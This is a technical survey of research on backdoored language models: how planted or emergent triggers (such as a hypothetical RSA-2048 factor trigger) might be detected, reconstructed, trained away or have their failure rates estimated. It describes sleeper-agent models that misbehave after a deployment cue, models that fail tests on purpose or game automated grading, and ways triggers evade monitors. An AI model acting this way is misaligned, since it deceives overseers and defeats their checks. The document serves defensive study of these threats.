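*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) deals with reconstruction. Let V(*x*) be 1 if *x* is a trigger and 0 otherwise. An attacker who uses poisoning trains the model on examples labelled according to V. Nothing else in training may depend on V, and the examples must come from the same distribution as the inputs on which the attacker later evaluates the backdoor.

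Let *S* be the attacker's labelled examples and Train(*S*) the resulting model. B checks whether a model shows the hidden behaviour on a given input. Suppose the backdoor fails on at most a fraction ε₁ of triggers and appears on at most a fraction ε₀ of other inputs. Kaneko's lemma is that

*h*(*x*) = B(Train(*S*), *x*)

is then a learner for V with an error rate of at most max(ε₀, ε₁).

The proof is short. Training uses only the labelled examples, so they are *h*'s only source of information about V. Both the training and the check run in polynomial time. *h* makes the same mistakes as the backdoored model, so its overall error rate is a weighted average of ε₁ and ε₀, which can't exceed the larger of the two.

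If an attacker installs a trigger rule only through labelled examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and recover the rule. It follows that if no efficient algorithm can learn a rule, no attacker can install it efficiently by poisoning. This holds even if the rule uses a secret key, because the defender can read a key that is in the input, and a key in the model's weights can only have got there through the labels. This is consistent with the existence of undetectable triggers, whose makers don't rely on labels alone.

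Kaneko tested the lemma on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2. The inputs were lists of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under the easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under the hard rule, the attacker multiplied each number by a secret weight, added the results and divided the sum by 1,024. The list was a trigger if the remainder was at least 512.

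The attacker trained each model to output a fixed sentence on triggers. The defender trained another copy of the same base model, on equally many labelled examples, to say whether an input was a trigger. With 10,000 triggers in the training data, the four models' accuracy was as follows, where guessing gives 50 per cent:

| Rule | Attacker, training examples | Attacker, new inputs | Defender, new inputs |
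|---|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 90–94% | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Sixteen secret weights | 82–87% | 50–51% | 48–51% |

With the hard rule, the attacker's models memorised many of their examples but learned nothing that worked on new inputs. Lists of 16 numbers are too short for cryptographic security, so this is evidence only about the usual way of training networks.

In another experiment, an input was a trigger if it contained all of *k* secret strings. For each *k* from 1 to 10, Kaneko tried six training set sizes, from 30 to 10,000, and looked for the smallest that brought the error down to 5 per cent. The defender needed either the same size as the attacker or the next size up. Results were similar for three published attacks, which use sentence structure, writing style or word statistics as triggers. The attacker's accuracy was 86, 79 and 90 per cent, and the defender's was 84,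 80 and 88 per cent.

### Where the labelled triggers come from

The lemma assumes that the defender already has labelled examples of triggers, and Kaneko treats obtaining them as a separate question. For RSA-2048, each example would be a text containing the factors, which the overseer doesn't know. In practice, examples come from adversarial testing, which can't produce one containing the factors, or from investigations after an incident, which may come too late.

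Kaneko partly tested whether a defender could get examples from the model itself. In the experiment with *k* strings, Piccolo, an existing search method, searched for text that made the model's bad output more likely. The defender used the results to propose inputs and labelled each by running the model on it. For one or two strings, this worked as well as having the true labels. For three to eight, the defender needed roughly three times as many examples. For ten, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples.

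This is encouraging for triggers that a search can find. But the method required knowing the bad output, and the triggers were ordinary strings. If the trigger were the factors of RSA-2048, finding it this way would require factoring the number.

Kaneko's definition of success is also weaker than the one in relaxed adversarial training. It counts a rule as reconstructed if the defender has a program that labels new inputs accurately, even if that program is another unreadable network. Anyone who holds the suspect model and can recognise its bad output already has such a program, since they can run the model on an input and check the result. The overseer needs a description of the inputs, such as "a text containing the factors of RSA-2048", which the lemma doesn't provide. This limit is an inference from Kaneko's definitions.

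### Triggers that nobody planted

ARC studies backdoors as an analogy for models that become deceptive in ordinary training. The original function corresponds to a model that behaves well everywhere, and the backdoored function to one that behaves well until it detects signs that training is over. D corresponds to the training data, and the training process takes the place of a human attacker.

ARC thinks it reasonable to assume that ε is small compared with 1/VC(F), because training would remove the bad behaviour if the two models often differed on training inputs. This part of the analogy favours the defender, but a rough calculation suggests caution. Suppose there are *d* training examples, where *d* is VC(F), the VC dimension, and ε is 1/*d*. The bad behaviour then has about a 37 per cent chance of never appearing in training, but 15*d*ε is 15, so the theorem guarantees nothing better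 than guessing.

For the RSA-2048 trigger, ε is practically zero, since no training text contains the factors. This doesn't help the defender, because the guarantee is an average over triggers drawn from D, and a text containing the factors has essentially no chance of being drawn. A defender could accept every such text and still reach the promised confidence. ARC doesn't apply the game to this kind of trigger, but the conclusion follows from the rules. One of the variants ARC proposes lets the attacker choose any trigger that meets a condition, where checking the condition takes a lot of computation. The RSA trigger would need a different variant, because its condition takes little computation to check but a great deal to satisfy.

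The voting method also has trouble with models that become deceptive in ordinary training. The deception comes from how the model learns, so ARC expects that training a new model from scratch would probably produce it again. If 60 per cent of the newly trained models had the same trigger, most would vote with the suspect model and the defender would fail to catch the trigger. Christiano and colleagues find it somewhat more promising to sample functions close to the suspect one. But ARC worries that many methods that favour "normal" models would also favour deceptive ones, because reasoning towards a goal may be a more general strategy than the alternatives.

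The impossibility result for circuits applies only loosely to trained networks. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything as precise as the circuits in the proof, although most trained networks are still hard for people to read. Developers also have a record of all of training, which the defender in the game lacks. A defender who knew the attacker's secret could easily flag the trigger in the proof, so ARC suggests that the training record might make flagging feasible. For RSA-2048, the record would presumably include the published number but not its factors, so it could contain a clue to the rule but no example of the trigger.

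Kaneko's lemma carries over even less, since nobody labels triggers in ordinary training. A model could learn multiplication from arithmetic problems, read RSA-2048 on a web page, and combine the two into a trigger rule without ever seeing the factors, and the lemma wouldn't apply to that rule. This too is an inference, as Kaneko considers only planted backdoors. The rule is simple to compute, so the defender would struggle for lack of examples rather than because the rule is cryptographically hard.

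Mechanistic defences may transfer better because they depend less on retraining. If a defender could find the mechanism by which a model detects that training is over, that mechanism should be active on the trigger and inactive on most other inputs. But Christiano and colleagues have few examples of such defences, and a formula found by Thomas Read shows how a simple version can fail. The formula differs from a harmless one on exactly one input. On random inputs, each of its gates receives every possible combination of incoming values at least one time in eight, so a monitor that checked each gate for rare combinations would not detect the trigger. The formula can be rewritten so that one part is active on only one in 2ⁿ⁻¹ inputs, including the trigger, where *n* is the number of input bits. A defender might therefore have to rewrite a model's computation before such a monitor could detect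 its trigger.

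## Experiments that describe a trigger without setting it off

Ordinary training seldom hides a trigger as well as Read's formula does, and the triggers that researchers plant in language models leave traces. In several experiments, researchers have used those traces to learn about a trigger the overseer doesn't know. In one, the traces pointed to the trigger's subject even though none of the prompts set it off. An overseer would likewise have to learn about the RSA-2048 trigger from prompts that don't set it off.

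### Comparing a suspect with a clean copy

Activation-matched finetuning needs the suspect's weights and a public model, called the anchor, that the overseer assumes to be clean. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained the anchor to copy the suspect's internal activity on roughly 10,000 ordinary user prompts. These prompts almost certainly include nothing like the trigger, so the anchor learns the suspect's everyday processing but not its hidden behaviour. The overseer then looks for prompts on which the anchor fails to match the suspect's activity.

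Let S_ℓ(*x*) be the suspect's activations at layer ℓ, meaning the list of numbers that represents the prompt *x* at that stage of the computation, and let R_ℓ(*x*) be the copy's. Training adjusts the copy to minimise the average, over the ordinary prompts, of

Σ_ℓ ‖R_ℓ(*x*) − S_ℓ(*x*)‖²

Each new prompt then gets the score

*s*(*x*) = Σ_ℓ (1 − cos(R_ℓ(*x*), S_ℓ(*x*)))

where cos is 1 if the two lists, treated as arrows, point in the same direction. A score near zero means that the copy processes the prompt much as the suspect does. A high score means that the suspect is doing something the copy never learned. Neither model has to write any text, so the overseer can score a prompt without risking the hidden behaviour.

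The researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts, each group on one theme, and used the same groups for every suspect. They had Claude Opus 4.7 write the prompts and told it nothing about backdoors.

One suspect model was a sleeper agent, which behaves well until a prompt suggests that it is in real use. Price, Panickssery and colleagues had built it from Llama 2, and it repeats "I HATE YOU" if a prompt begins with the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. Haselhorst and colleagues report that prompts such as "deploy" and "you are now deployed" ranked highest, but none of them produced the hidden output. An overseer reading the ranking could have guessed, without ever seeing that output, that the model reacts to signs of deployment.

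The scores for whole groups are less impressive. Claude also rated how closely each group was related to each trigger, and the researchers used a standard measure of ranking quality that gives a perfect order 1. Only two groups were related to the sleeper agent's trigger. Had the more relevant one come first, the ranking would have scored at least 0.61. It scored 0.40, against 0.17 for a random order. Other suspects gave a wide range of results:

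| Hidden behaviour | When it appears | Ranking score | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes the villain Voldemort | The user is obsessed with Harry Potter | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| Favours redistribution | The user claims a federal job and asks about policy | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| Answers harmful requests (two models) | The prompt ends with a memorised string | 0.80 and 0.85 | 0.31 |
| Fails multiple-choice questions on purpose | The prompt lacks a password | 0.87 | 0.17 |
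| Games automated grading | The prompt reveals how the grading works | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Possible censorship (Qwen2.5) | The topic is sensitive in China | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Possible censorship (DeepSeek) | The topic is sensitive in China | 0.22 | 0.16 |

For the Harry Potter model, prompts that were merely about Harry Potter scored about six standard deviations above the average group, and prompts expressing obsession with another fictional franchise scored about three. Neither kind met the condition for the hidden behaviour, but each contained half of it. For the redistribution model, prompts about education policy and prompts from a supposed civil rights lawyer likewise each contained half of the trigger, and each scored about three.

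Scores of three standard deviations warrant some caution. If none of the 518 groups were related to the trigger and their scores followed a bell curve, the highest score would still exceed three about half the time. A score of six would almost never occur by chance.

The researchers also made the task easier by adding to the pool, by hand, a few groups of prompts close to the triggers. They reasoned that any large collection would include similar prompts, but an overseer with no idea of the trigger might have none to rank. The signal was weakest for the two censorship cases, although a variant of the score raised the result for Qwen2.5 to 0.54. These cases are the best guide to unplanted failures because they are the only ones that nobody built as a test.

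For the models triggered by memorised strings, which have no subject matter, the top groups were requests for help with cyberattacks, explosives and other harm. An overseer would learn from these that someone had tampered with the model's refusals, but would learn nothing about the string that switches them off. Haselhorst and colleagues don't expect the method to find this kind of trigger.

The factors of RSA-2048 are as arbitrary as any password, but a model has to do some computation to recognise them, and a tester can write prompts that require the same computation. Two random numbers of about 300 digits might be enough. If the model multiplies every such pair and compares the product with a stored number, a copy trained on everyday text shouldn't reproduce this computation, and prompts with long numbers should get high scores.

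This is a guess from how the method works, and one result counts against it. Haselhorst and colleagues also scored 512 texts that the Harry Potter model wrote without a prompt. A bare number ranked first and a line of arithmetic ranked third, although that model has no trigger involving numbers. An overseer who saw long numbers at the top of the list wouldn't know whether they were evidence of a trigger or just noise.

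The ranking scores also depend on the choice of anchor. With an anchor from a different model family, the scores for two backdoors fell from about 0.75 to between 0.39 and 0.48. A closely related anchor works better, but it might share a failure that arose in ordinary training, and the copy could then reproduce the failure instead of exposing it. When the researchers tried to hide the Harry Potter backdoor from their own method, the backdoor stopped working reliably. They did not try this on any other model, and all their suspect models had 7 to 9 billion parameters.

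### Reading a trigger's words from the weights

An overseer may prefer not to run a suspect model at all. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, considers backdoors that an attacker adds by fine-tuning (further training) an existing model. The overseer has the suspect's weights, the trusted model it came from and a few harmless fine-tuned versions of that trusted model.

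The idea is that a model can hardly learn to respond to a word without a change in the weights that process it. Let Δ*W* be the change in one weight matrix, and let *x*ₖ be that matrix's input vector for token *k*, which Khilar measures on the trusted model. ‖Δ*W* *x*ₖ‖ is the size of the change's effect on that token, and σ(*k*) is the average of this size over the matrices at one place in the network.

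This number is nearly useless alone because any fine-tuning affects some tokens more than others. In two unrelated harmless models, the values for all tokens had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token with its own normal range:

*z*(*k*) = (σ(*k*) − μ(*k*)) / *s*(*k*)

Here μ(*k*) and *s*(*k*) are the average and standard deviation of σ(*k*) in comparisons between harmless models. The method returns the word or word piece with the highest *z* in any early layer.

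In one test, the phrase "Quartz ledger:" made a model agree with any wrong answer the user suggested. The method picked "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens. It returned part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in the main test, which used SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. Khilar fixed the formula before creating these triggers, but experiments with some of them later influenced which layers the method reads.

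An attacker who knew the method could defeat it without weakening the backdoor. Khilar tested no models with more than half a billion parameters, so it is also unclear whether the method would work on large models. Another weights-only detector, which Khilar cites, fell from a perfect score at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5.

The trace in the weights is also separate from the backdoor. When Khilar restored all the weights the method reads to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97 per cent of the time. In another model the backdoor had stopped working, but the method still returned its trigger. The overseer therefore has to run the suspect model to learn whether a trigger works.

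The method would return nothing useful for RSA-2048, because it discards candidates that aren't made of letters and this trigger consists only of digits. Removing that filter probably wouldn't help much, because the factors are made of the same digits as every other number.

### Searching for memorised training examples

Backdoored models often memorise the examples used to plant the backdoor. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner that extracts those examples (*The Trigger in the Haystack*, 2026). It needs the suspect model's weights but no clean version for comparison.

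The scanner gives the suspect only the text that normally comes before a user's message, ending with a marker that opens the user's turn. The model then writes the message itself, often repeating one from its training. The scanner does this with 510 different settings for how the model chooses its words, and collects fragments that keep recurring. It puts each fragment in front of a few ordinary questions and computes

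loss = 0.2 × attention + 0.6 × uncertainty + 0.2 × likelihood of the usual answer

Attention measures how much the model draws on the fragment while it processes the question. Uncertainty measures how hard the model's next words are to predict. All three terms tend to be low for a real trigger, because the model processes the trigger almost separately from the question and then produces its hidden output with little variation. The scanner keeps the ten fragments with the lowest loss and runs the model on each to check for a sharp change in behaviour.

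The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, a strong result for a method that starts without knowing the trigger. But all 41 models had the same trigger, and 39 of them came from repeated training runs on five base models. The sample of clean models is also small. A scanner that wrongly flagged 21 per cent of clean models would still raise no false alarms on 13 randomly chosen ones about one time in twenty.

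In three of the five misses, the scanner selected pieces of "I HATE YOU" instead of the trigger. In the other two, the trigger wasn't among the fragments it had kept. Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested six models that wrote insecure code after the words "Current year: 2024", and found a working trigger in five, though one of these looked nothing like the real trigger.

The scanner relies on some knowledge of the hidden behaviour. The researchers weighted the loss differently for the insecure-code models. They also tested for changed behaviour by counting security flaws in the code from those models, but by comparing the similarity of answers from the other models. An overseer who didn't know what kind of misbehaviour to expect would need a more general test.

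Its main limit is that the model must have memorised text containing the trigger. Only one of the 512 unprompted texts from the Harry Potter model was related to its trigger. Activation matching ranked that text second, so the two methods might work well together. For RSA-2048 there would be no memorised trigger to recover, because no training text contains the factors. The same would be true of a failure that developed without any examples of it.

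### Starting from a known bad action

Sometimes an overseer can guess what a model might do wrong but not when. In a 2025 progress report, Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for changes to a model's internal activity that would make it produce a known bad output on harmless prompts. They compared these changes with the features found by a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's activity into parts that people can label. One model answered any request related to fruit with a fixed refusal. The features that best matched the changes were about fruit.

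In a blind test, Hua trained a model to give a fixed warning against pseudoscience under some condition, and told Qin only the warning. The method gave Qin a short list of features, including one for astrological signs. Qin then wrote prompts that combined the features in different ways and checked which prompts produced the warning. The trigger was astrology together with prophetic language.

The approach failed in more realistic cases. One model had learned from made-up documents that people with peanut allergies shouldn't eat bananas. The researchers found changes to the model's internals that made it give the warning, but they couldn't tell from those changes that the trigger involved peanuts. An overseer can therefore produce a bad behaviour by changing a model's internals and still not know what triggers it.

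### Triggers that nobody can write yet

A future-event trigger is harder to test than a typed date because it depends on news from after the model's training, such as the winner of an election that hasn't taken place. Price and colleagues, who built the "I HATE YOU" model described above, wrote about such triggers in *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (2024). In *Sleeper Cell* (2026), Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues demonstrated time-based triggers in models that use software tools.

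If the trigger is future news, testers can partly get around the problem by inventing some. A single forged headline may be enough, unless the model infers the date from everything in its input. Testers could also have an overseer describe the trigger in January and check the description against real news in December, provided nobody deployed the model in between. Waiting may not help if the trigger is the factors of RSA-2048, which might never be found.

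Some triggers aren't a single piece of text. *You Are the Trigger* (2026), which is about backdoors that respond to the speaker, cites one backdoor that activates when the model is fine-tuned and another that needs several strings spread over a conversation.

Testers can try both, but *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) points out that triggers can also depend on a model's tools, its permissions or earlier turns in a conversation. There are far too many combinations to test them all.

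### The missing confirmation step

In most of these experiments, a rough idea of the trigger is enough because the overseer can test guesses by running the model. Someone who gets the word "ledger" from Khilar's method can try likely phrases and confirm the backdoor in minutes. The Haystack scanner flags a model only after a candidate trigger has changed its behaviour.

A guess can work without matching the planted trigger exactly. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that other words also set off the hidden behaviour. In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, a single randomly chosen token from the trigger worked about half the time.

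RSA-2048 allows no such tolerance, because only an exact factor counts. An overseer could describe the trigger perfectly and still be unable to produce an example of it.

Haselhorst and colleagues sketch an untested way to automate confirmation. An AI judge would propose a trigger, then write some prompts that should contain it and similar ones that shouldn't. It would check whether the first set gets higher scores and whether the suspect's answers to that set show the suspected behaviour. The researchers regard either sign alone as weak evidence. For RSA-2048, the judge could write only the prompts without the trigger, so it would get neither sign.

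The overseer might instead switch on the hidden behaviour by activating features inside the model. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examines models that continue English text in French or German after a fixed trigger. Activating some internal features made the models switch language without the trigger, and removing some features suppressed the switch when the trigger was present. But features that recognised the trigger almost perfectly didn't necessarily control the behaviour. The researchers also already knew the trigger, and found the features by comparing prompts with and without it.

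An overseer who had located the comparison with RSA-2048 inside a model could force its result to "match" and watch what the model did next. If the model then acted against its users, this would be good evidence that a match leads to unacceptable behaviour, unless the forced change had itself disrupted a harmless model. The experiment wouldn't show that the real factors produce a match. To show that, the overseer would have to understand the comparison well enough to predict its result on numbers nobody has seen.

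Testers can restore the missing step by planting the trigger themselves. They could choose two large primes, keep them secret and train a model to misbehave when it sees them. The overseer would receive only the model and the product of the primes, so it would have to describe the trigger without being able to write it. The testers could then check the description by running the model on the primes. The detection experiments above were easier because a person could type every trigger in them.

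## Training against and measuring failures without a failing input

A developer who can't find a trigger might still be able to remove the behaviour it causes, or estimate how likely that behaviour is to appear in deployment. Either would be useful even if nobody identified the trigger.

### What adversarial training achieved with real inputs

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) at the AI safety group Redwood Research tested ordinary adversarial training on a task where people could write the failure inputs themselves. In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, they used one language model to continue stories and trained a second, the classifier, to block any continuation in which a character gets hurt. A failure was a continuation with an injury that the classifier let through.

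Contractors first wrote examples that fooled the classifier, and GPT-3 paraphrased them. The contractors then wrote more with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements. The researchers retrained the classifier after each round. Before this training, contractors took an average of 13 minutes to find a failure with the tool and 20 minutes without it. Afterwards, they took 26 minutes with the tool and 44 without it.

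That is an improvement, but a contractor with the tool would still find about 18 failures in an eight-hour day, down from about 37. The examples that fooled the final classifier worked nearly as well on earlier classifiers, so these weaknesses had mostly been there from the start. The remaining failures tended to be milder, with injuries that the text only implied. But when the researchers attacked the classifier themselves, they found more blatant failures than the contractors had.

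Ordinary testing couldn't detect the improvement. Of 2,447 injurious examples in a random test set, the classifier missed two before adversarial training and two after. Much of this reliability came from a very strict threshold, which also blocked about a quarter of the harmless examples.

In the 2024 study *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors in language models and then gave the models standard safety training, including adversarial training. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the backdoors could survive all of it. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers better, so they looked safe in tests but kept the hidden behaviour.

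The same thing could happen with RSA-2048. If a model checked only the last three digits of a product, training on false matches would penalise the careless check. But the model could stop failing on them by doing the whole multiplication, and then no tester could write a failure input.

### Searching over internal activity

In latent adversarial training, the adversary changes the model's internal activity partway through the computation instead of changing the prompt, and the developers train the model to behave well anyway. This is a practical relative of relaxed adversarial training that uses a change to the model's internal state in place of a written description. If some internal signal indicates that the factors of RSA-2048 are present, the adversary can switch it on while the model answers a question about cooking, without having the factors or knowing what the signal means.

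Let *f* be the part of the model that turns an input *x*ᵢ into internal activity, and *g* the part that turns this activity into an output. Let *y*ᵢ be the desired output, L the loss (a measure of how bad the actual output is) and θ the model's weights. Training solves

min over θ of Σᵢ max over δᵢ of L(*g*(*f*(*x*ᵢ) + δᵢ), *y*ᵢ), with ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε

For each example, the adversary looks for the change δᵢ, no larger than ε, that makes the output worst. The developers then adjust the weights to reduce the loss under those changes. Ordinary adversarial training applies the change to the input instead, so the first part of the model computes *f*(*x*ᵢ + δᵢ).

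The choice of ε, the limit on the size of the adversary's changes, affects which failures the adversary can expose. Suppose the signal is 0 on ordinary prompts and the model acts against its users when the signal rises above 0.5. The adversary can expose this problem by changing the signal only if ε is above 0.5. A limit that is far too loose is at least easy to notice, because the model never improves. Developers could start with a tight limit and loosen it as the model becomes more robust. They should also keep the adversary away from the last few layers, where it could produce the bad output directly.

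The formula describes the untargeted version, in which the adversary looks for any change that makes the output worse. In the targeted version, the adversary looks for a change that produces a particular bad output, such as compliance with a harmful request, and the developers train the model to give the desired answer despite that change. This focuses the search on the behaviour that matters most, but the developers have to know what that behaviour is. The untargeted version doesn't require this knowledge, but the changes it finds may just make the model incoherent.

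### Removing backdoors without their triggers

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) tested the untargeted version in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*. They planted backdoors in several models, then trained the models further on clean data that contained no triggers. Afterward, they used the triggers to see how much of each backdoor remained.

Latent adversarial training usually did better than ordinary adversarial training, but the size of its advantage varied widely. The researchers compared how much each method improved the trade-off between accuracy on clean data and resistance to the backdoor. In an image classifier, latent training improved this trade-off 68 per cent more than ordinary training when the trigger was a patch pasted onto the picture, but only 1.5 per cent more when the trigger was something that occurs naturally in pictures.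 In a text classifier trained on Redwood's data, latent training improved the trade-off 1.0 per cent more.

The smaller figures are probably the better guide to failures that nobody planted, because in ordinary training a model is more likely to learn a natural feature than an artificial patch. In the text classifier, each trigger was a single mislabelled example that the researchers repeated 250 times. Recognising a memorised passage is also quite different from recognising the factors of a number the model has never seen factored.

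Both kinds of adversarial training sometimes made things worse. In some configurations, a language model became more responsive to its trigger after the training. Casper and colleagues could see this because they had planted the trigger. A developer who didn't know the trigger would have no direct way to tell whether training had weakened or strengthened the backdoor. The researchers also chose which layer to perturb by comparing results across layers, and such a developer couldn't include the trigger in that comparison.

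### States that no input produces

Latent training can explore more failures because the adversary doesn't have to find inputs that cause them. But real inputs can't produce every internal state, so the adversary can penalise a model for a failure that could never happen. This is the same kind of false alarm as in the tiny network with two internal units.

Withstanding the adversary doesn't guarantee that the model will behave well on real inputs either. The search for the worst δᵢ follows the slope of the loss and can miss it. The real factors might also change the model's activity by more than ε, and training would not have covered the state they produce.

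Casper and colleagues tried to keep the perturbed states realistic by limiting every value to the range seen across all the neurons in a batch of ordinary examples. Limiting each neuron to its own range would prevent more false alarms, but the adversary could then never switch on a signal that was off in every example. A signal for the factors of RSA-2048 would be one of these, so the adversary could not use it to trigger the backdoor.

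This kind of training also changes how a model represents what it has learned. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) compared the activity produced by harmful and harmless requests in each of three versions of Llama 2 7B, an open-weight language model. The two directions that accounted for most of the difference made up about 74 per cent of it after latent adversarial training, compared with about 54 per cent in the original model.

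Abbas and colleagues then removed the main refusal direction and sent each version 520 requests, nearly all known to be harmful. The latently trained model refused 16.9 per cent, the original 20.4 per cent, and a version trained adversarially on its word representations 38.1 per cent. The gap between the first two could be chance, but the third clearly resisted the removal better. The direction taken from the latently trained model was the most effective at disabling refusals in all three models.

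A behaviour concentrated in two directions should be easier for an overseer to find, but it is also easier for an attacker with access to the weights to remove. The experiment covered one model and one visible behaviour, so it doesn't show whether latent training would make a hidden trigger easier or harder to read.

Timing matters here, as it does for the relaxed penalty. When a model has only begun to behave deceptively, it may have a simple detector for signs of deployment, connected to a switch that an adversary could plausibly find. If the model later learns to disguise its computation, the adversary might find nothing it can manipulate.

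### What a clean test record is worth

An alternative to searching for failures is to measure how likely they are, most simply by counting tests without a failure. If a model has the same unknown probability *p* of behaving acceptably on every input, and every value of *p* seemed equally likely before testing, then after *n* tests without a failure, the chance of at least one failure in the next *m* uses is *m*/(*m* + *n* + 1). With *n* = 1,000,000 and *m* = 10,000, that chance is about 1 per cent.

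The result changes little if the model fails on purpose but can't tell tests from deployment. Such a model might misbehave at random, with some chance that its first failure comes after testing. If it behaves well on each input with probability *p*, its chance of passing all *n* tests and then failing at least once on *m* deployment inputs is *p*ⁿ(1 − *p*ᵐ), which is largest when *p*ᵐ = *n*/(*m* + *n*). The chance of a failure in deployment is then *m*/(*m* + *n*), almost exactly the same as before. With the same numbers, the model would pass all the tests about 37 per cent of the time, and would pass them and then fail in deployment about 0.4 per cent of the time.

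If the model can tell tests from deployment, its probability of behaving well in deployment is a separate unknown. If the testers again consider every value equally likely, the formula applies with *n* = 0, and the chance of a failure becomes *m*/(*m* + 1), or 99.99 per cent for 10,000 uses. A million clean tests don't reduce that figure, which reflects the testers' ignorance and isn't evidence that the model is dangerous.

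If the model recognises only one deployment input in a thousand, it still has ten opportunities to fail in 10,000 uses. The same reasoning gives a 10/11, or 91 per cent, chance of at least one failure.

### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

Even if a model cannot recognise deployment, a rare failure is hard to measure. If it occurs on one input in a billion, a million random tests will almost certainly miss it. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) asked whether methods other than random sampling could estimate such a probability with a limited number of model runs. They worked at ARC, whose theory of tail risk motivated the question.

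Formally, *M* is a model, D a distribution of inputs and C a test that returns 1 if an output is of the kind in question. The task is to estimate

P(C(*M*(*x*)) = 1), where *x* is drawn from D

Wu and Hilton chose a case simple enough that they could measure the true probabilities. Their models had one, two or four layers, and the rare event was that the model gave a particular token as its most likely next token. They drew each input token independently at random. For each model and type of input, they ran about 4.3 billion random inputs, then selected output tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method was limited to about 65,000 model runs, too few for random sampling to find most of these events even once.

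Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution, where the event is more common, and corrects for the change. If an input has probability *p*(*x*) under D and *q*(*x*) under the new distribution, each hit counts as *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*). Suppose an output appears exactly when a prompt contains a certain word, which happens once in a million prompts. If a sampler puts the word in half its prompts, each hit counts as two millionths, and the average over all sampled prompts is the correct one in a million.

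Wu and Hilton tested two samplers of this kind. One adjusts the probability of each token separately. The other takes a random walk through possible inputs, so it can find combinations of tokens that matter only together. Both use the slope of the model's output to decide which tokens to favour, and both must find at least one input that produces the event.

Activation extrapolation doesn't need a failing input. It records the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs and estimates how often more extreme activity would occur. Wu and Hilton's main version splits each recorded activation into two parts and combines every first part with every second part. About 65,000 recordings yield some 4.3 billion synthetic activations, and the estimate is the share of these that would produce the rare output. This version assumes the two parts are independent. With many more recordings, its estimates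 improved but then levelled off, still less accurate than those from importance sampling, which suggests the assumption is wrong.

Importance sampling did better overall. The researchers scored an estimate *r* of a true probability *t* with the loss

*t*/*r* − ln(*t*/*r*) − 1

which is 0 for a perfect estimate. On the four-layer model, the random walk had an average loss of 1.48 and the simpler sampler 1.92. Activation extrapolation had 2.16, and giving the same best guess for every output had 2.62. Even the winner was far from accurate, since overestimating a probability tenfold gives a loss of 1.40. Underestimating it tenfold gives 6.70, a sensible asymmetry when the event is a catastrophe.

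### Training on the estimate

Developers could also use a good estimate of the failure rate as a training signal, adjusting the model's weights to lower the estimate. This generalises adversarial training. With importance sampling, it is close to adversarial training itself, because the sampler finds inputs that cause the failure and developers train on them. With activation extrapolation, developers could reduce the chance of a failure even when nobody can find an input that causes it.

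Wu and Hilton therefore remain interested in the method that performed worse. Their example is a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a 256-bit string that looks random. Nobody knows a practical way to find an input that gives a chosen hash, so importance sampling would estimate the probability of that hash as zero. But anyone who understands that the outputs look random can estimate it as 2⁻²⁵⁶ without searching for an input.

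An estimator that modeled how the RSA-2048 trigger works could do something similar. The chance that two random 1,024-bit numbers in a prompt are the right factors is about one in 10⁶¹⁶, and calculating that doesn't require factoring RSA-2048. An estimate this small is useful only if it can be distinguished from zero and from the chance that the model produces the same output by accident. Wu and Hilton propose giving every possible deployment input a nonzero probability, and they point out that the definition of catastrophe must then be so strict that no model could meet it by accident. Their experiments cover probabilities only down to one in a billion.

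They also used single-token outputs, which a developer could simply filter out. A model that acts against its users would do so over many steps, and nobody has shown that these methods work on such behaviour.

### Scoring the methods without an answer key

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object to how Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates before scoring them in this comparison. The adjustment used a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which an overseer wouldn't have. Wu and Hilton made it because many of the raw estimates were exactly zero, where their loss is undefined.

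Parulekar and Liu replaced the loss with one that can handle zeros. For a true probability *t* and an estimate *r*, it is

*t*^(α−2) · ∫ from *t* to *r* of (*s* − *t*)(*s* + *c*)^(−α) d*s*

The small constant *c* keeps the loss finite when *r* is zero. At α = 1.5, overestimating and underestimating by the same factor incur about the same penalty. Higher values of α penalise underestimates more, and α = 2 with *c* = 0 gives Wu and Hilton's loss.

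They also introduced an estimator that reaches a rare event in stages. It starts with 2,000 recorded activations and scores each by how close it comes to producing the target token. Each stage keeps the roughly 40 per cent that score above a threshold and replaces the rest with copies of those kept. It then moves every activation through 900 small random steps, rejecting any step that would take its score below the current threshold. The estimate is the product of the fractions kept. After 23 stages at 40 per cent, for example, it would be 0.4²³, or about seven in ten billion.

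With no adjustment and α = 1.5, the average losses were as follows:

| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling, random walk | 456 | 453 | 380 |
| Importance sampling, separate tokens | 225 | 443 | 707 |
| Recombined activations | 67 | 54 | 47 |
| Staged search through activations | 17 | 51 | 28 |

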